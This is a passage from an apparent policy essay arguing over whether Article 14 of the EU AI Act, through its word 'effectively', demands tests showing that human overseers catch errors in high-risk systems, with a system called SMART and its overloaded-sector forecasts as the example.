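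Defenders of Article 14 can point to the word "effectively". Oversight is not effective if nobody presses the button in time, and a regulator could reasonably ask for trials that show whether people catch errors. The Act also requires developers to test high-risk systems against measures chosen in advance, and those measures could include how well people oversee the systems. A law that covers everything from recruitment to medical devices could hardly prescribe one experiment for all of them, so the details belong more naturally in technical standards.

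That defence depends on standards writers and regulators requiring something the Act does not spell out, such as joint testing under the time pressure of the real job. For a system like SMART, the tests would measure how many overloaded sectors the specialists in Washington, the command centre and the local manager all miss when the forecast shows nothing unusual.
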